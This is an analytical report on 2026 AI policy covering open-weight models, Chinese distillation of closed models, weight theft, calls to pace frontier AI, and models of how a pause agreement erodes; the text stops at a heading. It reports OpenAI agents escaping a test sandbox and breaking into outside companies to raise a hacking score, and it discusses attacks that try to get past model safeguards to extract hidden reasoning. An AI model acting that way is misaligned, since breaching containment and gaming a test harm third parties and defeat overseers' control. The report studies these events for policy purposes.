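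Agreeing on such a rule would be harder than enforcing it, because China would give up more. Its companies lead in open models, which bring them customers and the government goodwill abroad, while the strongest American models are closed anyway. China might accept the rule in return for more American chips, which would also reduce its companies' need for other people's data centres. But Amodei's first recommendation is to refuse China those chips, and anyone who fears a Chinese lead more than open release will agree with him. Limits on the most dangerous abilities look more achievable. The Chinese spokesperson spoke of working with other countries against the spread of AI technology and loss of control over it, and Amodei thinks cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it serves China's interests too.

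If nothing changes, the next developer to publish a model of this size will most likely be Chinese. Moonshot and DeepSeek have the strongest record. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with between 5 and 10 trillion weights, though it may keep those private as well. Companies could also take a cheaper route that neither government could easily block. K3's weights are public, and China's draft does not apply to them. Any company with a few hundred chips can download them, continue the training as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and publish the result from any country.

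## Distillation and theft of closed models

Customers of a closed model can train another model on its answers. American companies and security agencies have accused eight Chinese firms of doing this on a huge scale. If the accusation against one of them, Moonshot, is true, some of Kimi K3's ability came from closed models. This is the best evidence for the argument that capability would spread even without open release. Stealing the weights would transfer a model's capability more completely. Distillation and theft are both much easier for a government or a rich laboratory than for a small group.

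### Learning from a paid service

Companies legitimately train one model on another's outputs all the time, for instance to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about competitors who use somebody else's model without permission. A campaign of that kind goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gets access, often through resellers that run thousands of accounts and hide who is asking.
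2. It sends the model a very large number of prompts about the skills it wants, such as programming.
3. It saves the answers, discards the poor ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning.

A model's reasoning is more useful than its answers for training another model. DeepSeek could improve other companies' models cheaply because it had all of R1's reasoning to train them on. American developers mostly hide their models' reasoning, and much of the dispute over distillation concerns attempts to make those models reveal it.

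*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes three further ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one: writing new practice problems, removing errors from the training set, and grading the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for long tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether a translation of a whole codebase into another programming language kept every feature.

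Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distillation significantly improved models in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese firms had collected. The models also improved at biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about either. If that is right, refusing dangerous questions will not protect a company, because general reasoning ability carries over to dangerous subjects.

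A model distilled from a closed one does not keep the original's safeguards. This is the main safety concern in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the big American developers founded. The student model's size limits how much it can learn, and small students learn facts especially poorly, as DeepSeek's experiments showed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) adds that distillers still need a minimum amount of compute.

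### What the American companies alleged

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in writing that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese firms accessed its models through third-party routers and had moved beyond copying reasoning to more elaborate methods.

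In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not say who was behind it.

In September Anthropic raised the number of firms to seven. These are its figures for four of them, partly as given in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026):

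| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Two large pools of fake accounts |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded requests from people using its models in other companies' tools |
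| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | June to July | Rotated a small set of fake accounts |

The other three were Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi went to Claude, and that Moonshot showed them Claude's replies.

As evidence for the February campaigns, Anthropic cited matching internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Such records could well identify a customer, but only Anthropic holds them, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic also bars Chinese firms from its models, and since September 2025 it has barred companies they majority-own, as its head of national security told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).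 Even ordinary use by Alibaba's engineers would therefore break the rules and require a disguise, so the fake accounts alone do not prove distillation. The volume and pattern of the requests are better evidence.

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, then backed the companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms, adding StepFun to the list, and called distillation the "critical core" of these firms' development. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

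However, the advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they name only the original R1 release, from early 2025. They also say that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, though Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3, and Anthropic's own report from the same month says Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to the older Opus models. The agencies may have evidence they did not publish, but the published advisory adds less to Anthropic's case than the backing of three agencies suggests.

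The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on distilling the reasoning of leading models, including some on avoiding detection. Researchers with ties to the Chinese military wrote many of the papers.

### Replies from the accused and from outsiders

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to Fox News in February. DeepSeek had partly answered the question the year before, when reviewers of its R1 paper raised it. The company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but that its base model was trained on a large amount of web text, which would have included some AI-generated text. The Chinese government rejected the allegations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies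 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Others pointed out that the accusers had trained their own models on books and web pages without asking. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This weakens the claim that training on other people's output is theft, though it doesn't make the allegations false. Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate that the American companies themselves treated such training as a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic has asked Congress to make it clearly illegal.

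Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objected that people in Washington had turned an accusation against three of those laboratories into a claim about the whole country. Anthropic's longer list in September weakened that objection, since its seven firms include most of China's best-known developers of open models.

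*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils, makes a more technical objection. It argues that distilled data mainly gives a model a start, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where another model's answers don't help. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any such start. If American companies cut off access, Chinese laboratories could pay experts to write solutions, as Western laboratories already do, or have their models generate many answers and train on the correct ones. The paper concludes that losing access would not hamper them "massively".

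This is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but less so for long tasks that need a strong model as judge. CNAS also thinks China's industry for expert-written data is underdeveloped. The Zyphra researcher doesn't know how big the industry is, but expects it could grow quickly if anyone needed it.

### How much distillation has helped

In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. It says that countering distillation could add roughly seven months, bringing the lead to about 15.

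IFP credits the seven-month figure to "a US industry estimate". That industry sells closed models and wants the government to act against distillation, so the figure is best read as what the accusers believe. The eight-month lead is also only one of several estimates; Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models was about four months.

Nobody has a good way to measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. According to CNAS, the direct test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but analysts have neither the base model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which is consistent both with distillation and with companies using their limited chips to build skills they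 can sell. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips rented through a cloud service in Thailand, which would also help explain that model's performance. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, called the gains from distillation "substantial" but could not put a precise number on them.

CNAS cites a calculation by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion. An equal split among the three firms would give each 8 to 21 times that amount, which is a lot of data but not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS says. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 25% as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Much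 of that is probably repeated context rather than new reasoning.

Anthropic's Amodei wrote in his July statement that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. Epoch AI, which does not share Anthropic's commercial interest, reaches a similar view in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A laboratory with less compute can find better methods of its own, copy the leaders' methods, or train on their models' outputs, but only finding better methods gives it a chance of getting ahead. Epoch AI adds that catching up makes it easier to get ahead later. That matters for a pause, because the owner of a distilled model can keep improving it with reinforcement learning.

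### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has an exact copy and can do anything with it that people can do with an open model. Unlike someone distilling the model, the thief doesn't need to start with a good model of their own.

The usual baseline is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. It describes 38 ways of getting at weights, among them stolen passwords, flaws in software, physical access to the machines, tampering with equipment before delivery, and bribed or coerced staff. It then grades defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

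| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought AI companies would need help from the national security community to reach its fifth level of security. Two years later, IFP wrote that well-resourced state-backed attackers could still steal weights and that the companies could not prevent it. When Anthropic tightened security for its strongest models in 2025, it acknowledged that its new standard was meant to stop sophisticated criminals and did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company.

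One of Anthropic's measures at the time was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Kimi K3's files come to 1.56 terabytes, and closed models of the same class are probably similar in size. A thief could copy that much data in three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need 144 days at one megabit per second, which gives the company a reasonable chance of noticing.

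Few thefts of closed models have been confirmed, and in the known leaks of weights, someone with permission to have the files passed them on. LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an OpenAI staff forum the year before, but not into the systems where the company builds its models. The lack of any known theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an intelligence agency would want to keep such a theft secret.

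The laboratories have also had trouble containing their own models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during a test without being told to. Although this was not a theft of weights, IFP considers it another reason to build properly isolated data centres. RAND estimates that a data centre at Level 4 or 5 would cost $37 million to $50 million for a trial version and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. The larger one would cost about as much as training a leading model, so a company is unlikely to build it unless a government requires it or pays for it.

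### Who would get the capability anyway

The three routes differ most in who can use them.

| | Open release | Distillation through a paid service | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the capability | Anyone, though the largest models need many chips | Developers with a good model of their own to train | The thief, most likely a state agency |
| How soon | The day of release | Weeks or months after the model goes on sale | Hours or days after a successful break-in, perhaps before the model is on sale |
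| Quality | Full | Below the original; best in reasoning and programming | Full |
| Cost to the recipient | Nothing for the weights | Access fees and post-training | A major intelligence operation |
| Can anyone stop it? | Only before release | Partly; the seller can slow it | Partly, with very expensive security |

The reply is largely right for a well-resourced state, whose agencies could probably steal a frontier model and whose companies could distil one. Keeping weights private would still delay such a state by some months, and perhaps by more than a year if the industry's estimate is roughly right. But no government should base a treaty on the assumption that its main rival lacks the capabilities of a model already on sale.

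Small groups are unlikely to break into a leading laboratory, but they can afford to buy answers from its models. Z.AI collected 770,609 exchanges in ten days through 273 accounts, according to Infobae, nearly as many examples as DeepSeek used for R1. Each account averaged fewer than 300 exchanges a day, about what one busy programmer's tools might generate. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a dataset the size of R1's would cost $160,000.

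Distillation can't replace open release for small groups, because they also need a model to train. Pre-training one as good as DeepSeek-V3 takes millions of dollars and a large cluster, so in practice a small group would start from open weights and use distillation mostly to improve them. Small groups also benefit indirectly from distillation by larger companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba allegedly learned from closed American models and then published many of their own, and CNAS notes that other developers can freely distil from those. If these companies had kept their weights private, much less of what they learned would have reached anyone else. However, K3 and its predecessors will remain good starting points for small groups whatever anyone decides about future releases.

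A thief might also publish a stolen frontier model. A state has good reasons to keep such a model to itself, but a criminal or an angry employee might post it online, where anyone could download it. A limit on open release would therefore also require good security at the laboratories.

Distillation is easier to slow than theft, although when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Z.AI gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities because the model's defences were harder to get past, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Restricting access works, but it also keeps useful models from honest customers.

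Model owners can still miss distillation. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them with Anthropic, so no single company sees a whole campaign. Some developers also buy records of other people's conversations and never contact the model's owner. Since April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly shared information about suspicious use through the Frontier Model Forum. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai observed that this was not among the forum's publicly stated purposes. IFP wants Congress to protect such sharing from competition law. The three security agencies suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, which would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

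An international limit on compute would catch only some distillation. Training a model of 32 billion weights on one pass over all of Alibaba's exchanges would take between 2.7 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, several times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Training on a dataset the size of R1's would take about a hundredth of that limit. A treaty could also forbid training on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Inspectors would have help enforcing this rule from the companies that own the models, which keep the logs and have a strong commercial reason to look for violations. But the rule would mostly protect American firms, so China would want something in return.

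## The 2026 calls to slow down and the fear of being overtaken

Open release, distillation and theft all help developers who are behind, so anyone considering a slowdown has to ask how long their lead would last. In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories asked for the means to slow AI development, and in September the head of Anthropic said the industry should start doing so. The usual objection was that China would catch up, and two analyses later in the year quantified that risk.

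### A letter from inside the laboratories

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a hacking test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had long favoured moving fast, then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

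A week later, laboratory staff published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. They want the effort to be international and to cover "automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The term refers to AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, and the companies think this may be close. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

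In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop immediately. The 2026 signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, but many of them worked for the companies that would have to slow down.

The central request of the 2026 calls to slow down concerns the development of models, not their release. OpenAI could therefore endorse it and also sign the letter defending open weights that Microsoft had organised the same month. In practice the two subjects overlap, since people could use a released model to automate research.

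### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had no good use for the time. He writes that models then could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, and he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Nora Belrose had made a similar point against a pause in 2023.

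Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent that time on alignment.

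By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. Training would continue. He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
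3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can, and take the problem of verification seriously.

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He therefore repeats his July calls for chip controls and action against distillation. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. On his reasoning, a wider lead would give democracies more time to slow down.

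According to Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'*, Amodei had discussed open models in his July statement and also argued there that the worst case would be a model an authoritarian state trained in secret and never released. Embedded evaluators would work much better for closed models than for open ones, because these evaluators see only what happens inside the company.

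### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump dismissed the calls the day after the essay appeared. He wanted to keep the American lead and said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

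This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called it in a headline. Each side would rather both slowed down than both raced, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explains what a lead would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. He argues that a lead matters when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as undetectable attacks on weapons systems. He also cites a warning that widening the lead carries a risk, because Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

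The Chinese replies concentrated on Amodei's motives. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that global pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open-source models are challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost and performance, and that Amodei wants to protect his company's advantage. Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Xiang has identified a real difficulty, because a country that expects to fall further behind under an agreement has little reason to sign it. More hopefully, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Chinese standards officials have themselves said that AI needs monitoring because it may escape human control.

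Others doubt that China would overtake at all. mtslive, in *America First*, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China would spend about ten years building its chip industry, accept a lag of one or two years in models, and try to win through applications. If this is right, a short American pause would disrupt China's plans less than the word "race" suggests, although China could still move ahead if the United States paused for long enough.

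### What Trump and Xi agreed

Reuters reported that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss the safety of frontier AI in mid-September, ahead of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping on 24 September. The United States announced the result the next day. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks that the United States calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

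An incident channel would help if, for instance, one country's agents broke into the other's computers, but it does not limit what either country trains or publishes. It resembles the joint declarations that MIRI's gradual approach would start with. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that if the two powers set the pace between them, other countries will have less say.

### How a follower catches up with a leader that stops

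In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, states the catch-up objection mathematically. He wanted a test for agreements like Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a five-year pause by the United States and China.

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower's progress has two parts:

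dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B) + δ · (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at a speed set by a, grows at the rate γ as the follower gets more compute, and rises with φ because better models speed up research. The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap each month and stops if the follower catches up.

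A follower far behind learns a lot, and one that has nearly caught up learns little. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a and the gap is G when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the leader halts and a follower six months behind starts out moving as fast as the leader did, with 80% of that speed coming from diffusion. The follower closes about 70% of the gap in six months. The remaining 30% takes another six months because diffusion fades as the gap closes, leaving the follower at a fifth of its original speed by the end. It catches up after 12 months, twice its original lag.

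In the full model, which includes growing compute, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan calculated this figure by working out how much diffusion would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, both of which were judgements by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Because the 12 months is an input, the model isn't evidence that China would need a year to catch up. With the same catch-up time, the constant-speed formula gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

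A follower that relies on its own research catches up sooner. In Gan's model, one that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it needs only 4.4 months. The time is shorter than the original lag because compute doubles every six months, so the follower makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had. Any diffusion would shorten it further.

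### Why an agreement gets weaker

If both countries stop and agree to inspections, the gap in capability stays the same, but the stock of chips keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarts its programme late in the pause has more compute than it would have had at the start, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The response window is that catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's own work.

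Gan asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With these payoffs, neither country gains by cheating if m is at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 0.056.

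The two conditions are compatible only while the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

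The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost each country more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8. By then a cheat could not catch up before the pause's scheduled end, so the calculation no longer applies. If it costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

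Other changes move the date considerably:

- If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a violation, cooperation lasts until month 14.8. If it needs two, it lasts until month 10.9.
- If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the date is also month 10.9.
- If both countries verifiably do the same safety research during the pause, cooperation is worth more to each of them, and it lasts until month 25.5.

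The weakening comes from growth in compute, so a treaty that also froze each country's stock of AI chips would largely prevent it. In Gan's equations, the window would then stay at 12 months. This supports controls on chip production, which many plans treat as an extreme measure. Better methods could still shorten the window, and Gan doesn't model methods that people outside the agreement might discover during the pause.

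### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that the payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. The precision of "month 18.9" therefore reflects only how accurately he solved the equations.

The minimum monitoring that makes cheating unattractive would also leave a large chance of cheating successfully. At the start of the pause, it would have only a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time, so a cheat would succeed about two times in three. The agreement holds because a failed attempt would do the cheat so much harm. To cut a cheat's chance of success to 10%, governments would need m to be about 0.19, more than three times what either country in the example would pay.

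The dates also change when Gan replaces his chosen risks with those of his own scenario, in which a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Racing is then so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a violation, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

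The benefit of cheating is also uncertain. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because it has far more compute for its own research. Gan treats being overtaken at the frozen frontier as decisive, but a temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts.

The general conclusion is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute grows during a pause, a secret restart gets faster, so inspection has to get better or cheaper to compensate.

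### What published weights would change

Gan never discusses open weights, though he notes in one sentence among the limitations that publishing capabilities affects diffusion between countries. His equation is still useful for thinking about publication, because different kinds of release change different parts of it.

If the leader published its best model, the follower would match the leader's capability that day, and the response window would disappear. The diffusion term can't represent this jump because it closes only a share of the gap each month.

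If somebody else published a model halfway between the leader's and the follower's, the follower could start from there. In the simplified example, halving a six-month gap reduces the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. Doubling the rate of diffusion would have nearly the same effect. This could happen if the leader published detailed methods or stopped policing distillation. If developers published better training code, the follower's own research would speed up, and this benefit would not shrink as the gap closed.

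Releases by the follower instead help third countries catch up. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it raised every other country with enough chips to roughly the level of a leading Chinese laboratory, but brought China no closer to the American frontier. Gan's model has only one follower and includes monitoring costs only for the two parties. With several followers starting close to the frontier, the parties would have to monitor all of them or accept that an outsider might pass them both.

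Publishing weights also weakens an assumption behind his risk figures. In most of them, the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. On that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's development remains dangerous afterwards, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 94%. Published weights make continued danger more likely, because more people would be developing powerful systems and nobody could stop them all.

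### ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, asked what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. Its analyst estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely.

The estimate combines two sources. Epoch AI compared the release dates of models and found that Chinese ones have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. This is a different measure from its four-month figure for open models in 2026. IFP started from compute. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP concluded from past trends that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about half, or 6.5 months.

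The conversion from compute to months is plausible. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, a year of frontier progress is equivalent to a 13-fold increase in compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have cut the compute needed about threefold a year, which together are equivalent to a 15-fold increase. The estimate for distillation is much weaker. IFP based it on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and in another report credited a similar figure to an industry estimate.

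The analyst thinks the true lead is probably about two months longer than release dates show, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese ones tend to release quickly. The headline figure of six to seven months doesn't include this. The analyst also thinks that, besides gaining from distillation, followers can wait a few months and buy training data and practice environments much more cheaply. The analyst calls all of this "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader.

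These estimates suggest that if the United States restricted its laboratories' compute or their use of AI for research, it would lose part of its lead but probably keep the rest. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so losing some compute shortens the lead less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, halving American compute would take a little over three months off the 13-month lead. The estimates also suggest that if laboratories instead kept building but tested each new model for six months before release, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the real gap might widen.

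The second prediction depends on distillation being as important as the analyst thinks. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences keep working, Chinese companies will already be getting less data, so a delay would deprive them of much less. The analyst doubts they will, because a model's actions remain visible when it writes code even if its reasoning is hidden. Programming is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research. An average lead of seven months may therefore overstate the American lead in the ability that worries Amodei most.

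Another weakness of delaying releases is that laboratories would keep improving their models in private, where they use AI to help build its successors. The analyst accepts that holding models back does not pace development.

### Stopping, slowing or waiting

ChinaTalk and Gan agree that a follower who learns from the leader loses much of that help when the leader stops, but they disagree about how strong the follower is by itself. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories have about a sixteenth of American compute, or 6%. In the closest of Gan's examples to that figure, the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed. That follower catches up in 9.1 months, and cooperation lasts only until month 8.0. ChinaTalk's compute figures therefore make Gan's agreement considerably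 more fragile.

MIRI's estimate of around six months for the nearest Chinese company would be roughly right if that company kept going at full speed throughout.

| Who stops | Basis | Time until the next developer catches up |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | MIRI's estimate | About 6 months |
| The United States alone | ChinaTalk's figures, if China keeps its pace or loses all help | About 6.5 to 13 months |
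| A leader six months ahead | Gan's main example | 12 months, by assumption |
| A leader six months ahead of a follower with equal compute and no diffusion | Gan | 4.4 months |
| The United States and China, without enforcing the halt elsewhere | MIRI's estimate | Perhaps a couple of years |

The last estimate may already be too long. MIRI made it before K3 came out, and a laboratory in a third country could now start from K3's weights.

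If the leader stopped completely and alone, a rival would probably catch up in six months to a year. That is enough time to investigate an incident or improve security, but it falls short of the upper end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A leader who used all of it would also have no time left to respond to anything that happened at the end.

A slowdown could last longer. In Gan's main example, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it keeps just 0.86% of its compute on capability research, because it has far more compute than the follower's effective amount. The gap would become very small, though, and the required share would be several times higher if the follower had a sixteenth of the leader's compute. In Gan's simulations, a rule that slows development when the monthly risk gets too high raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader late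 in the process, when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Spreading the delay evenly works much better there.

ChinaTalk's conclusion is more encouraging for a government that wants to regulate its own companies first. If a moderate slowdown shortens a lead of seven months or more by a few months, the United States doesn't need an agreement with China before it requires safety tests. That seems right for modest rules, but not for a halt of several years. Both Gan's figures and MIRI's suggest that such a halt would require an agreement with China and some way of dealing with everyone else.

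In each of these cases, the leader has to keep its best weights private, and a longer halt gives thieves more time to try to steal them.

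## AI 2040: Plan A and openness as an aid to verification

Secrecy protects a leader's advantage, but it also stops other countries from checking what the leader is doing, so some researchers think openness could make an agreement easier to keep. The most detailed case for this is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows the United States and China year by year through a deal called Plan A, and the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, companies would publish nearly all of their research, but even their own researchers could not see or copy the weights of a frontier model.

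### How the deal would work

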